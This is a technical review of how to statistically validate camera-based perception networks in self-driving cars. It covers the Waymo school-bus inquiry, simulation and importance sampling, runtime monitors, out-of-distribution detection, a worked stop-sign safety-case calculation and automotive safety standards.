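NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the school-bus update had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the new software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is separately examining incidents in Austin from January 2026 and has not yet determined their cause.

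The regulator's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the fix compares counts, not rates. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly twelve more months passed before the inquiry. If incidents had continued at the same monthly rate, about 86% of them would have come after the fix, so "a majority" could mean no improvement or a considerable one. The count does show that cars with the update still passed stopped school buses. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

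Waymo's filing lists 12 citations for passing stopped school buses in the 50 days from 25 September to 14 November 2025. To show at 95% confidence that an update has cut that rate by 90%, the same fleet would have to drive for about 125 days of term time without a citation. If Waymo changes the relevant software during that time, the count starts again. Citations also depend on a camera or a police officer noticing the car. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove on, but neither Waymo's recall filing nor NHTSA's notice gives the number of encounters.

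## Can simulation and targeted test selection replace missing samples?

A fleet may take months to encounter enough stopped school buses or closed lanes to support a safety claim about them. Developers therefore stage such situations on test tracks, recreate them in simulators or search old recordings for them. These methods can quickly produce a thousand difficult cases. Whether those cases can replace randomly sampled road data depends on the purpose of the test.

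### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Suppose a tester collects 200 images of stop signs half hidden by branches, and the network misses 20 of them. The developer now knows of a weakness and can collect training images to correct it. How much these misses add to the network's overall miss rate on the road depends on how common such signs are. If they make up a share f of all stop signs, the misses add 10% · f. At f = 1% that is 0.1 percentage points, half of the permitted 0.2%, and at f = 3% the misses exceed the limit on their own. The 200 images don't show how large f is. Even the 10% is doubtful as a miss rate for half-hidden signs unless the tester picked the images at random from all such signs, because people who look for hard cases tend to pick the hardest.

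*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) relates scenario-based and mile-based testing of cars to an old distinction in software engineering. Debug testing looks for faults wherever testers expect them. Acceptance testing draws inputs with the same frequencies as in actual use, so it can estimate a failure rate. Scenario-based testing, in which developers divide the operational design domain (ODD) into types of situation and run selected examples of each, is closer to debug testing. Mile-based testing takes situations as they come and is closer to acceptance testing.

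One might expect scenario-based testing to be better at least at finding faults, but this depends on where the fault lies. If a fault causes a failure in a share q of all driving situations, t random situations all miss it with probability (1 − q)^t. If the tester instead spreads the t tests equally over n classes of situation, and the fault occurs in only one class, where it causes a failure with probability d, the tests miss it with probability (1 − d)^(t/n). Here are two invented faults, with 10,000 tests and 100 classes:

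| | Fault in a rare class | Fault in a common class |
|---|---|---|
| The class's share of driving | 0.01% | 20% |
| Failure rate within the class | 10% | 0.1% |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that random tests find it | 10% | 86% |
| Chance that equally spread tests find it | over 99.9% | 10% |

Scenario-based testing does better than mile-based testing if the faulty class makes up less than 1/n of driving (here 1%), and worse if it makes up more. In this example, the equally spread tests almost certainly find the rare fault and probably miss the one that causes twenty times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Their model also assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no new ones, which is optimistic for a neural network.

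### Sampling from a model of the road

Scenario-based tests can still yield a failure rate if the tester knows each class's share of driving and weights the results accordingly. Wiesbrock proposes a systematic way to obtain these shares:

1. Describe the ODD as a list of features, each with a few possible values, such as calm, weak, moderate or strong wind. Every combination of values is one class.
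2. Take the frequency of each value from statistics, and describe how the features depend on one another. Software then calculates a probability for every class.
3. Draw classes at random with these probabilities and turn each into a concrete test case. If the class specifies a "fast" vehicle, for example, the software picks a speed between 50 and 150 km/h.
4. Stop after a number of tests fixed in advance from the target and the tolerated risks of error.

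The dependencies in step 2 matter. Suppose 30% of stop signs come up at night and 10% in rain. The share that comes up on rainy nights could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If the network misses 5% of signs on rainy nights, those misses could add between 0 and 0.5 percentage points to its overall miss rate. Wiesbrock's software fills such gaps with simple assumptions, for instance that faster railway lines tend to have gentler curves. The worked example is a railway, and many of its frequencies are placeholders. A detailed trial on a real AI system is still to come.

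The same probabilities can correct an unrepresentative test. In Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, the testers who measured 94% and 86% both get the correct 90.7% if they weight their results by the shares of the two animals in Germany. They lose some precision because each has only 100 images of one animal. Their standard errors are 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 representative images.

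This correction works if the test images within each class are a random sample of that class, or if the network fails equally often on all of them. To meet the second condition, Wiesbrock advises dividing the classes further until failure rates within each are likely to be equal, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. Suppose the network misses 0.1% of signs by day and 2% at night, where the 2% averages 0.5% on lit streets and 5% on unlit ones, and a third of the signs it passes at night are on unlit streets. If only a tenth of the night images in the test show unlit streets, the measured night rate is 0.95%. Weighting by the correct share of night driving, 30%, then gives an overall miss rate of 0.36%, but the true rate is 0.67%.

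A tester can check the assumption by splitting a class in half and comparing the miss rates. With 150 lit and 150 unlit night images, the network would miss about one sign in the first group and eight in the second. If the true rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But this check reveals only differences that someone thought to look for. Groups based on the network's internal structure, like those of Peleska and colleagues, avoid this limit. A developer could count how often each group occurs by running the network on unlabelled road images.

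Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare the usual way of building image collections to quota sampling in opinion polls, where interviewers fill a quota for each age group but choose whom to ask. This is reliable only if, among other things, the choice within each group is close to random, and in practice quota samples have often differed from good random samples. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that test sets have little statistical foundation and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for cars. They accept that all X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, and a manufacturer could similarly record images at random moments across its fleet. The sample would represent that fleet's driving, though not necessarily driving in a new market.

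Listing the classes is much easier than finding their frequencies. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) list 22 things that can degrade a car's camera, from lens scratches to an unstable power supply. They group these into five types of cause and make a grid of situations for each. After leaving out impossible combinations, the grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. If causes of different types can occur together, there are about 81 million combinations. The grids are meant for writing requirements and contain no frequencies, so a network that passed a test in every cell would still have an unknown failure rate.

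### Making rare failures common

A tester who can generate test cases doesn't have to generate them in their natural proportions. Importance sampling produces more of the cases where failures are likely and gives each a smaller weight. An input's weight is its probability on the road divided by its probability in the test. The same formula is used to reweight existing test data, but here the tester chooses the test population.

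Suppose that 1% of stop signs are half hidden, and that the network misses 10% of those and none of the others. Its true miss rate is 0.1%. A test on 1,000 random images of stop signs would contain one miss on average, and 37% of such tests would contain none. If the tester instead uses half-hidden signs for 50% of the 1,000 images, the results must be weighted to reflect how common each kind of sign is. Each half-hidden sign has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other sign has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. About 50 misses with a weight of 0.02 give the correct rate of 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 53,000 images for the same precision.

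The tester has to know how often branches half hide signs on real roads, which a simulator can't measure. If 3% of signs are half hidden instead of the assumed 1%, the true miss rate is 0.3%, but the estimate is still 0.1%. The tester also has to know roughly where the failures are. If the network unexpectedly misses one fully visible sign, that miss has a weight of 1.98 and raises the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If such misses exist but none turns up in the test, the estimate is too low, and its small standard error makes it look reliable.

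In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues tested a classifier for German traffic signs on images with random noise added to every pixel. They trained a second neural network on 40,000 examples to predict which images the classifier would get wrong. An optimisation program then searched for the smallest amounts of noise that should cause an error, since these are the most likely failures. The researchers drew the final test samples around these failures.

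At a true error rate of about 2 in a million, this method needed 418,983 samples for a relative error of 10%, about one fortieth of the 18.2 million needed for random sampling. The comparison is approximate because, by the usual formula, 18.2 million random samples would contain about 36 errors and give a relative error of 17%, and reaching 10% would take about 50 million. The reduction shrinks quickly for more common failures. At an error rate of 0.09%, the method needed 44,204 samples instead of 90,239. The rates that matter for the stop-sign network are close to this, so the method would only halve the number of samples needed there.

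In the easier case, the estimate was also 9% below the value from random sampling. The search ran for 72 hours and stopped after 100 likely failure points, although many more existed. Arief and colleagues say that their method has a much weaker guarantee than an earlier one that computes only an upper bound, which was 14 times the true rate in the rare case. Above all, both rates describe only how a classifier performs when artificial noise is added to a fixed set of images. Estimating a failure rate on the road would also require the true distribution of dirt, weather and viewing angles.

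Importance sampling can also be applied to whole driving situations. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car that follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the one in front stops. They replaced the camera images with an error model that predicts how likely a real detector is to detect the other vehicle, based on 14 variables such as the vehicle's position and how much of it is hidden. They fitted this model to the detector's results on 37,498 objects in real images, so the simulator didn't have to produce realistic pictures.

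A test that produces many failures can still be useless for measuring how often they happen. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the simulated car never crashed. The adaptive method ran ten rounds of 100 simulations and, after each round, shifted the detection errors towards the moments that brought the car closest to a crash. The car crashed in 52 of the final 100 runs, and weighting those crashes gave a crash probability of about 5 in 10^15. A cruder method, which made the detector miss the vehicle half the time at any distance, caused 77 crashes in 100 runs. But its estimate was lower by a factor of about 10^33, because its crashes involved misses that the real detector would almost never make.

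Even the better estimate is weak evidence about crash risk on real roads. The error model treats misses in successive frames as independent once the 14 variables are known, which don't include weather or time of day. If one vehicle in a million had an unusual shape that the detector never recognised, the crash probability would be at least 1 in a million, or 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the method needs a well-calibrated error model.

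### How similar are simulated and real results?

Most simulation tests use images, and differences between simulated and real images can mislead a developer. The network may pass in the simulator but fail on the road, which can hurt people, or it may fail because of a flaw that exists only in the simulator, which wastes engineering time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviews 235 studies of these differences. While 107 compare sensor data or perception results, only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, so there is much less evidence on whether passes and failures in simulation match those on the road.

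Simulated camera images can differ greatly from real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared them using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. Purely simulated images scored 0.21 against real ones. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements, scored 0.93 and reduced the laser scanner's error by more than 60%. But the vehicle typically worked at distances of only 40 to 120 cm, so the figures may not apply to a full-size car.

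Differences between simulated and real data affect how well networks perform. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on real data, and they improved almost steadily as the share of real training data grew. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that vehicle detection also got worse when a network moved between simulated and real data, mainly because the sensor data differed. Real data sets recorded with different cars and sensors show similar gaps. When training and test data came from the same type of sensor, the ranking of the networks stayed the same. A simulator may therefore be good enough for choosing between two networks even if the failure rates it produces are wrong.

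Diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators, could make simulations look more real. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) ran three unchanged networks on 96 real road images and on generated copies of the same scenes. With the basic generator, the area that one network marked as drivable overlapped by only 38% between the two versions. The highest overlap, 58%, came from a generator whose images were so poor that the researchers classed it as a failure. Image quality was therefore a poor predictor of whether the network would give the same answer on both versions. The generators had learned to imitate computer-rendered copies of the scenes rather than the photographs, so other generators might do better.

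The researchers also looked for the parts of each image that most influenced the network's output. On 60 further pairs of images, the similarity of the outputs barely correlated with the similarity of these parts. A network might recognise a real stop sign by its lettering and a simulated one by its unnaturally clean outline. It would give the right answer both times, but a simulated test with dirt on the lettering would be misleading. The evidence is tentative, since the method's ranking of the generators was unreliable for two of the three networks. The experiment used single images. Generated video would also have to keep a sign's appearance consistent from frame to frame, or the simulated car would get fresh chances to recognise a sign that a real car would keep missing.

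### From a simulated failure rate to a real one

Zhao and colleagues propose to judge a simulator by how well it estimates the failure rate instead of by its images. Their measure, risk estimation fidelity, requires the rate estimated in simulation to lie within a tolerance ε of the rate estimated on the road, with probability at least 1 − α. The two estimates differ because of sampling error in the real data, sampling error in the simulated data and the simulator's bias. More simulation reduces only the sampling error in the simulated data.

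In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They set the tolerance ε at 2 percentage points and require a 95% probability that the real and simulated rates differ by no more than that. The probability is only 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. An improved simulator passes, and 50,000 further runs give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a very narrow interval. Widening that interval by 2 points on each side gives a range for the real rate of 0.7% to 5.0%, at 90% confidence.

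The 500 real situations alone give 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so the 50,000 simulated runs add nothing. A smaller tolerance would make them useful, but showing that a simulator meets it takes more real data. Suppose the stop-sign network misses 0.1% of signs and the tester wants a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated images, the tester would need about 3,800 real images to show that the simulator meets this tolerance. With that many, the tester could check the 0.2% limit directly and allow two misses.

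Simulation can reduce the need for real data more if each real drive has a simulated copy, as in the NVIDIA study of distances at intersections, because much of the chance variation then cancels out. Without such pairs, a simulator is most useful for finding failures and comparing versions. Zhao and colleagues point out that similar failure rates in simulation and on the road don't show that the same situations cause the failures, so a simulator that matches the overall rate may still be wrong about specific situations, such as encounters with school buses.

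### Coverage and mutation scores

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests run. Researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks, for example by counting the neurons that respond strongly to at least one test image. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which neuron coverage of this kind did not correlate significantly with the number of wrong answers or faults that a test set revealed.

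Mutation testing works better. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, and counts how many of them the test set exposes. In the standard version, a test set exposes a mutant if it contains at least one image that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong. TEASMA uses this score to predict how many of a network's faults a test set can find:

1. Collect the network's wrong answers on the training images and group similar ones. Each group counts as one fault.
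2. Draw many subsets of the training images. For each subset, calculate the mutation score and the share of faults with at least one example in it, and fit a curve to the results.
3. Calculate the mutation score of a new test set and read the predicted share of faults off the curve.

Across seven networks and six image collections, the predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points. Two other scores, which measure how varied or unusual the test images are, were off by 17 and 18 points. A developer can make the prediction before paying for labels, to help decide whether a test set is varied enough to be worth labelling.

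The mutation score depends heavily on its definition. In one of the paper's examples, four images of handwritten digits expose both mutants, for a score of 100%. A stricter formula, which counts the digit classes on which each mutant fails, gives the same images a score of 25%. TEASMA therefore fits a separate curve for each network instead of using the score directly.

The score and the predicted share of faults both ignore how often each fault occurs on the road, so neither is a failure rate. Suppose the stop-sign network has ten kinds of fault, and a tester adds one example of each to 1,000 easy images. The test set reveals all ten faults, and the network misses 10 of 1,010 signs, or 1%. That 1% reflects the tester's decision to add ten hard images. On the road, these faults might affect one sign in a million or one in twenty. TEASMA also derives its faults from the training images and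 assumes that the test images are similar. If the training data contain no snow-covered signs, the faults it counts don't include missing such signs, and a test set without snow can still get a perfect score.

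## How can test results, runtime monitoring and data quality be combined in one safety argument?

A safety claim for the stop-sign network depends on its test result, how often the car leaves the tested conditions, how many of the network's misses the car catches while driving, and how many test labels are wrong. A safety case has to combine all of these in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kläs and colleagues express the numerical part of this argument as a single inequality. They also want a separate argument that the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, because a network can meet its target and still have faults that would be easy to remove.

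### Two kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor in the vehicle flags inputs or outputs that are likely to be wrong, so that the system can react. Some monitors check for doubtful outputs while the car is inside its ODD, such as "no stop sign" for a dark, blurred image. Others check for inputs from outside the ODD, where nobody has tested the network.

Calibrated uncertainty is a way of finding doubtful outputs. A confidence score of 99% is calibrated if the network is right on 99% of the images that get this score, which is often not the case. An uncertainty wrapper, proposed by Kläs and Sembach in 2019, leaves the network alone and estimates its failure rate from outside. A simple version works like this:

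1. The developer takes labelled images that played no part in training and groups them by things the car can measure, such as darkness, rain and the network's own confidence.
2. For each group, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure rate.
3. In the car, software assigns each new image to a group and flags the image if the group's bound is too high.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 of 100,000 stop-sign images fall into groups that the monitor flags. The network misses 85 signs in those images and 115 in the other 90,000. The monitor then catches 85 of the 200 misses by flagging a tenth of all images. The other 115 misses occur in images that look ordinary.

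Other monitors check values inside the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use one that records the ranges of values in a late layer during correct detections. It flags any later detection whose values fall outside those ranges.

The simplest way to notice that the car has left the ODD is to compare its position, speed or weather readings with fixed limits. That doesn't help with conditions no sensor reports directly, such as a new sign design. SafeML, a statistical method, instead compares recent inputs with the training data. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, in *Keep your Distance*, describe the procedure:

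1. During development, store how the values of each image feature are distributed in the training data, separately for each class.
2. While driving, collect a buffer of recent inputs and calculate the same distributions.
3. Measure the distance between old and new. If it is below a threshold, trust the network. If it is slightly above, collect more data, and if it is far above, take another action, such as handing over to a human.

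One of the distances SafeML can use is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

D = max |F_train(v) − F_drive(v)|, over all values v,

where F(v) is the share of images in which the feature is at most v. If 10% of the training images are darker than a certain level and 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.6.

Farhad and colleagues calculated that their driving simulation needed 91 inputs per decision, and added a margin to reach 120, or four seconds of driving, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres. SafeML therefore seems better suited to detecting fog or a foreign country than one snow-covered sign, which changes only a small part of some frames. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, calls for detecting both single unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole.

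The evidence for SafeML is mixed. In a test on German traffic signs, the network was so accurate (99.73%) that there were hardly any errors to detect, so the researchers left one class of sign out of its training. With a suitable threshold, the distance then completely separated wrong answers from correct ones, but most of the wrong answers came from the omitted class. In the simulator, a model classified driving style instead of images. Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as wrong only if all 120 answers in it were wrong, which makes errors easier to detect. Even so, the balance of true and false alarms was much worse for dangerous drivers than for moderate ones.

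### What the car does with a warning

Kläs and colleagues list several possible reactions. The car can switch to a second algorithm that is less capable but proven safe, slow down, ask the driver to take over, or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. At a junction where the monitor flags the answer "no stop sign" as unreliable, the car could approach slowly enough to stop if there is a sign after all.

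Their calculation counts every flagged miss as harmless, which is correct only if the car's reaction always works. If the car still crossed without stopping after one in ten flagged misses, a monitor that catches 30% of misses would make only 27% of them harmless. The monitor's false-alarm rate also matters, because an unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous.

### Why most alarms are false

When bad inputs are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Let b be the share of bad inputs, d the probability that the monitor flags a bad input, and a the probability that it flags a good one. The share of alarms that are real is

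b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · a).

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, provide realistic values for d and a. They built monitors from large pretrained image models and set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary street images raised an alarm. The best monitor then missed 16% of the images from a data set of unexpected objects on the road, so d is 84%. Suppose that 0.05% of the images a car meets come from outside its ODD, and that the monitor detects them equally well:

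| Per 100,000 images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from outside the ODD | 42 | 8 |
| 99,950 from inside the ODD | 4,998 | 94,952 |

There are 119 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.04%. If the car passed ten stop signs an hour and the monitor checked one image of each, there would be a false alarm every two hours and a real one about every 240 hours. That may be tolerable if the car only slows down, but a driver who gets a warning each time will probably stop taking the warnings seriously.

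Combining monitors catches more errors but also adds false alarms. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another checked for unusual brightness, colour or texture, and the third was the monitor of internal values described above. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors, but they also raised false alarms on 31% of all images.

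That is only slightly better than chance, because the monitors rejected 41% of the images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. The monitor of internal values did better on its own, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

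The inequality of Kläs and colleagues doesn't include false alarms. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every miss and get full credit, although the car could never drive normally. A safety case therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms.

### The stop-sign calculation

In this calculation, a violation is a missed stop sign that the car doesn't flag. The target is a violation rate of at most 0.2% at 99.99% confidence, and the developer has 100,000 representative test images, each showing a stop sign. Four quantities enter the inequality:

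- p is the upper confidence bound on the miss rate inside the ODD, from the test.
- q is the share of use that takes place outside the ODD.
- d is the share of misses inside the ODD that the monitor flags.
- g is the share of use outside the ODD that the car detects.

The requirement is then

p · (1 − q − d) + q · (1 − g) ≤ 0.2%.

All undetected use outside the ODD counts as failure, because there are infinitely many possible inputs there and nobody can test them representatively. Kläs and colleagues add the evidence one piece at a time:

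1. **The test alone.** With q, d and g at zero, p may be at most 0.2%, which gives the limit of fewer than 149 misses mentioned earlier.
2. **Use outside the ODD.** The car may cross the border into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. Experts estimate q from past vehicle positions, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed. The estimate rises with time, and at the chosen date it is 0.05%. The limit on p falls to (0.2% − 0.05%)/(1 − 0.0005), or 0.15%.
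3. **A monitor for doubtful outputs.** At a miss rate of 0.2%, the test contains about 200 misses. The monitor flags 85 of them, or 42.5%, but with so few misses the lower confidence limit for d is only 30%. The limit on p rises to 0.15%/(1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or 0.21%.
4. **A location check.** Half of the use outside the ODD takes place abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99% of that, so g is 0.495. The limit on p rises to 0.25%.
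5. **Label errors.** If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and each wrong label hides a miss, the limit on the measured miss rate is 0.1 percentage points lower throughout. With the test alone, the network must then miss fewer than 64 signs.

| Evidence included | Limit on p | Most misses allowed in 100,000 | Limit with 0.1% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.20% | 149 | 0.10% |
| Use outside the ODD | 0.15% | 106 | 0.05% |
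| Monitor for doubtful outputs | 0.21% | 161 | 0.11% |
| Location check | 0.25% | 192 | 0.15% |

Each row includes the evidence in the rows above it. The miss counts come from the exact binomial formula, which gives a maximum of 149 misses where Kläs and colleagues write "less than 149", and 64 where they write fewer than 64. All inputs except the test are illustrative, and Kläs and colleagues leave trials on real applications for future work.

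### Does the calculation hold up?

A misprint in step 2 of the paper simplifies p(1 − q) + q to 1 − p(1 − q), which would make a violation almost certain. The correct result is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which matches the paper's numbers. In the monitor's term, the paper also subtracts the full p · d, but only misses inside the ODD count there, so the remaining share should be p(1 − q)(1 − d). This error changes the result by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

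The 200 misses in step 3 are a more serious problem. Measuring the monitor requires them, but a network that misses 200 signs fails the test, which allows only 161 misses when the monitor is credited and 192 when the location check is credited too. A network with fewer misses might pass but would provide less evidence about the monitor.

Counting the misses that the monitor didn't flag is simpler. There are 115 in 100,000 images, which gives an upper bound of 0.16% at 99.99% confidence. Undetected use outside the ODD adds 0.025 percentage points, for a total of 0.186%, and the network passes. The paper's method multiplies two pessimistic bounds, so it gives 0.206% for the same data and the network fails. Direct counting still depends on the location check, without which the total would be 0.21%.

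The label-error step is too generous when the monitor is included. The formula applies the monitor's 30% catch rate to misses hidden by wrong labels, but the developer measured that rate on misses that the labels revealed. If we assume that the monitor catches none of the hidden misses, the limits in the last two rows of the table fall from 0.11% to 0.07% and from 0.15% to 0.11%.

Confidence that several bounds all hold is also lower than confidence in each one alone. If the bounds on the miss rate and on the monitor each hold with 99.99% confidence, both hold with at least 99.98% confidence, whether or not their errors are related. A Bonferroni correction restores the 99.99% and makes the test only slightly stricter. Even if five estimates shared the tolerated 0.01% equally, the number of misses allowed in the basic test would fall only from 149 to about 144. Direct counting needs only one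 statistical bound for the test and the monitor together. The figure for use outside the ODD relies on expert judgement, though, so no formula can give it 99.99% confidence. Kläs and colleagues ask the experts to make their estimates pessimistic enough to reach that level.

The inequality still omits many possible problems with test data. Kläs and colleagues say the data must be unseen, representative and correctly labelled, but they quantify only the third condition. Dependence between images could matter more than everything in the table. With 50 images per drive and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the 100,000 images would count as only about 6,400 independent ones, and the basic test would allow about 16 misses instead of 149.

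### The same argument with 1,000 images

With 1,000 images, the argument fails at the first step, because even a perfect score leaves the bound at the 0.92% calculated earlier. That is more than four times the target, and use outside the ODD increases it further.

The monitor can't close the gap. If the network misses nothing, there are no misses to measure the monitor on, so the argument can't give it any credit. A network with a miss rate of 0.2% would miss two signs in the test on average. If the monitor flagged both, the lower limit on its detection rate would be 1% at 99.99% confidence and 22% at 95%. Counting unflagged misses directly doesn't help either, because the best possible count is zero, which again gives an upper limit of 0.92%.

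To pass without an unflagged miss, the developer needs 4,601 images for the test alone and about 6,130 if 0.05% of use falls outside the ODD. The location check reduces the second figure to about 5,260. At 95% confidence, about 1,710 would be enough. All these figures assume perfect labels.

### Can a learned detector of the unknown earn credit?

Kläs and colleagues give numerical credit to the location check but not to learned or statistical out-of-ODD detectors such as SafeML, because nobody can measure what share of out-of-ODD inputs these detectors catch. That would require a representative sample of everything outside the ODD, and none exists. A developer can measure how often a detector raises false alarms inside the ODD, where a representative sample can be collected. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence.

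Theory partly supports them. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning to detect unfamiliar data is impossible in several settings, but add that some of the proofs' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. The developer has only finitely many samples of familiar data, and the space between them could belong to either kind.

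The result changes if every outside input is more than a distance τ from every inside input. The detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training sample. This rule never accepts an outside input, and false alarms become rarer as the training samples fill the inside region. Garov and Chaudhuri also find that detection is learnable if the two populations don't overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly.

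A developer who could prove such a gap for road scenes would have a good case for numerical credit, but the proof would require knowledge of the outside, which the developer lacks. Many conditions probably have no gap, since light snow turns into heavy snow gradually. Filling the inside with samples is also hard, for the same reason that a fine division of driving conditions leaves most categories empty.

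Each benchmark covers only some kinds of unfamiliar data, and results vary widely between benchmarks. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that marks unfamiliar parts of road images. With its threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of familiar pixels in a test with small obstacles on the road, but 23.4% in another dataset. Both rates were the lowest among the methods compared. The 0.04% figure covers only the road area of each image, because standard benchmarks of this kind ignore everything else, such as buildings and sky (*Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, 2026). The detector also takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres.

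The monitors that Keser and colleagues tested show similar variation. With false alarms at 5%, one monitor missed 16% of the images with unexpected objects, none of those with dense artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain. Unfamiliar images are also not always the ones on which a network fails. When the researchers discarded the three quarters of a set of Indian street images that looked least like the German training data, one network's score for labelling the scene rose only from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100.

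Laser scanners have the same difficulty. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 drives in sun, cloud, rain, snow and darkness, some with objects such as ladders and shopping carts that the networks had not seen in training. To catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, the best detector had to flag 33% of the known points as well. When the threshold was fixed beforehand on separate drives, of all the points that were either unknown or flagged, only about 1% were both. Results also varied by network. One scoring rule ranked unknown points above known ones 90% of the time with one network but 51% of the time, barely better than chance, with another.

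Giving the detector no credit makes little difference in the stop-sign example. After the location check, undetected use outside the ODD accounts for only 0.025 percentage points, so even a perfect detector could remove no more than that. It would matter much more if the manufacturer excluded snow-covered signs from the ODD and 2% of the signs the car passes were covered in snow. Counting all of these as failures would put the violation rate at ten times the target, regardless of the test results. To meet the target, the car would have to detect at least 90% of them, and more to leave room for ordinary misses.

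In that case, the developer could measure the detector, because snow is a known condition that people can sample. If the detector flagged all of 180 randomly chosen images of snow-covered signs, the developer could be 99.99% confident that it catches at least 95% of such images. Snow would then use up half of the 0.2%, and the developer could claim numerical credit for snow alone. Nobody can randomly sample unforeseen situations, so a credit of zero seems right for those.

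## What evidence do automotive standards and regulators require?

Four standards bear on a car's perception network, and published accounts of them mention no minimum number of test samples. Instead, the manufacturer has to set a performance target, justify it, and show that its data are good enough to check whether the network meets it. The rules that governments adopted or amended in 2026 work in much the same way.

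### Four standards

| Standard | Subject | Example for the stop-sign network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory error corrupts the network's parameters |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Poor performance although nothing is broken | The network misses a sign because the sun is low |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | The training data contain too few signs at dusk |
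| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Safety cases for vehicles that drive themselves | The argument for the whole car leaves out missed signs |

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain how the three ISO documents fit together. ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, such as design errors. ISO 21448 adds insufficiencies in the technology, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare, and in the specification, such as the omission of a sign design that nobody thought of. These insufficiencies become dangerous only under certain "triggering conditions", which the developer has to look for. Most failures of a perception network come from insufficiencies, since the network runs exactly as built and still gives a wrong answer.

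Neither standard gives specific guidance on a component whose behaviour depends on its training data and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to fill that gap. (A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) The specification applies to the trained network and the AI system around it, but an ordinary program that crops the camera image before the network receives it still falls under ISO 26262.

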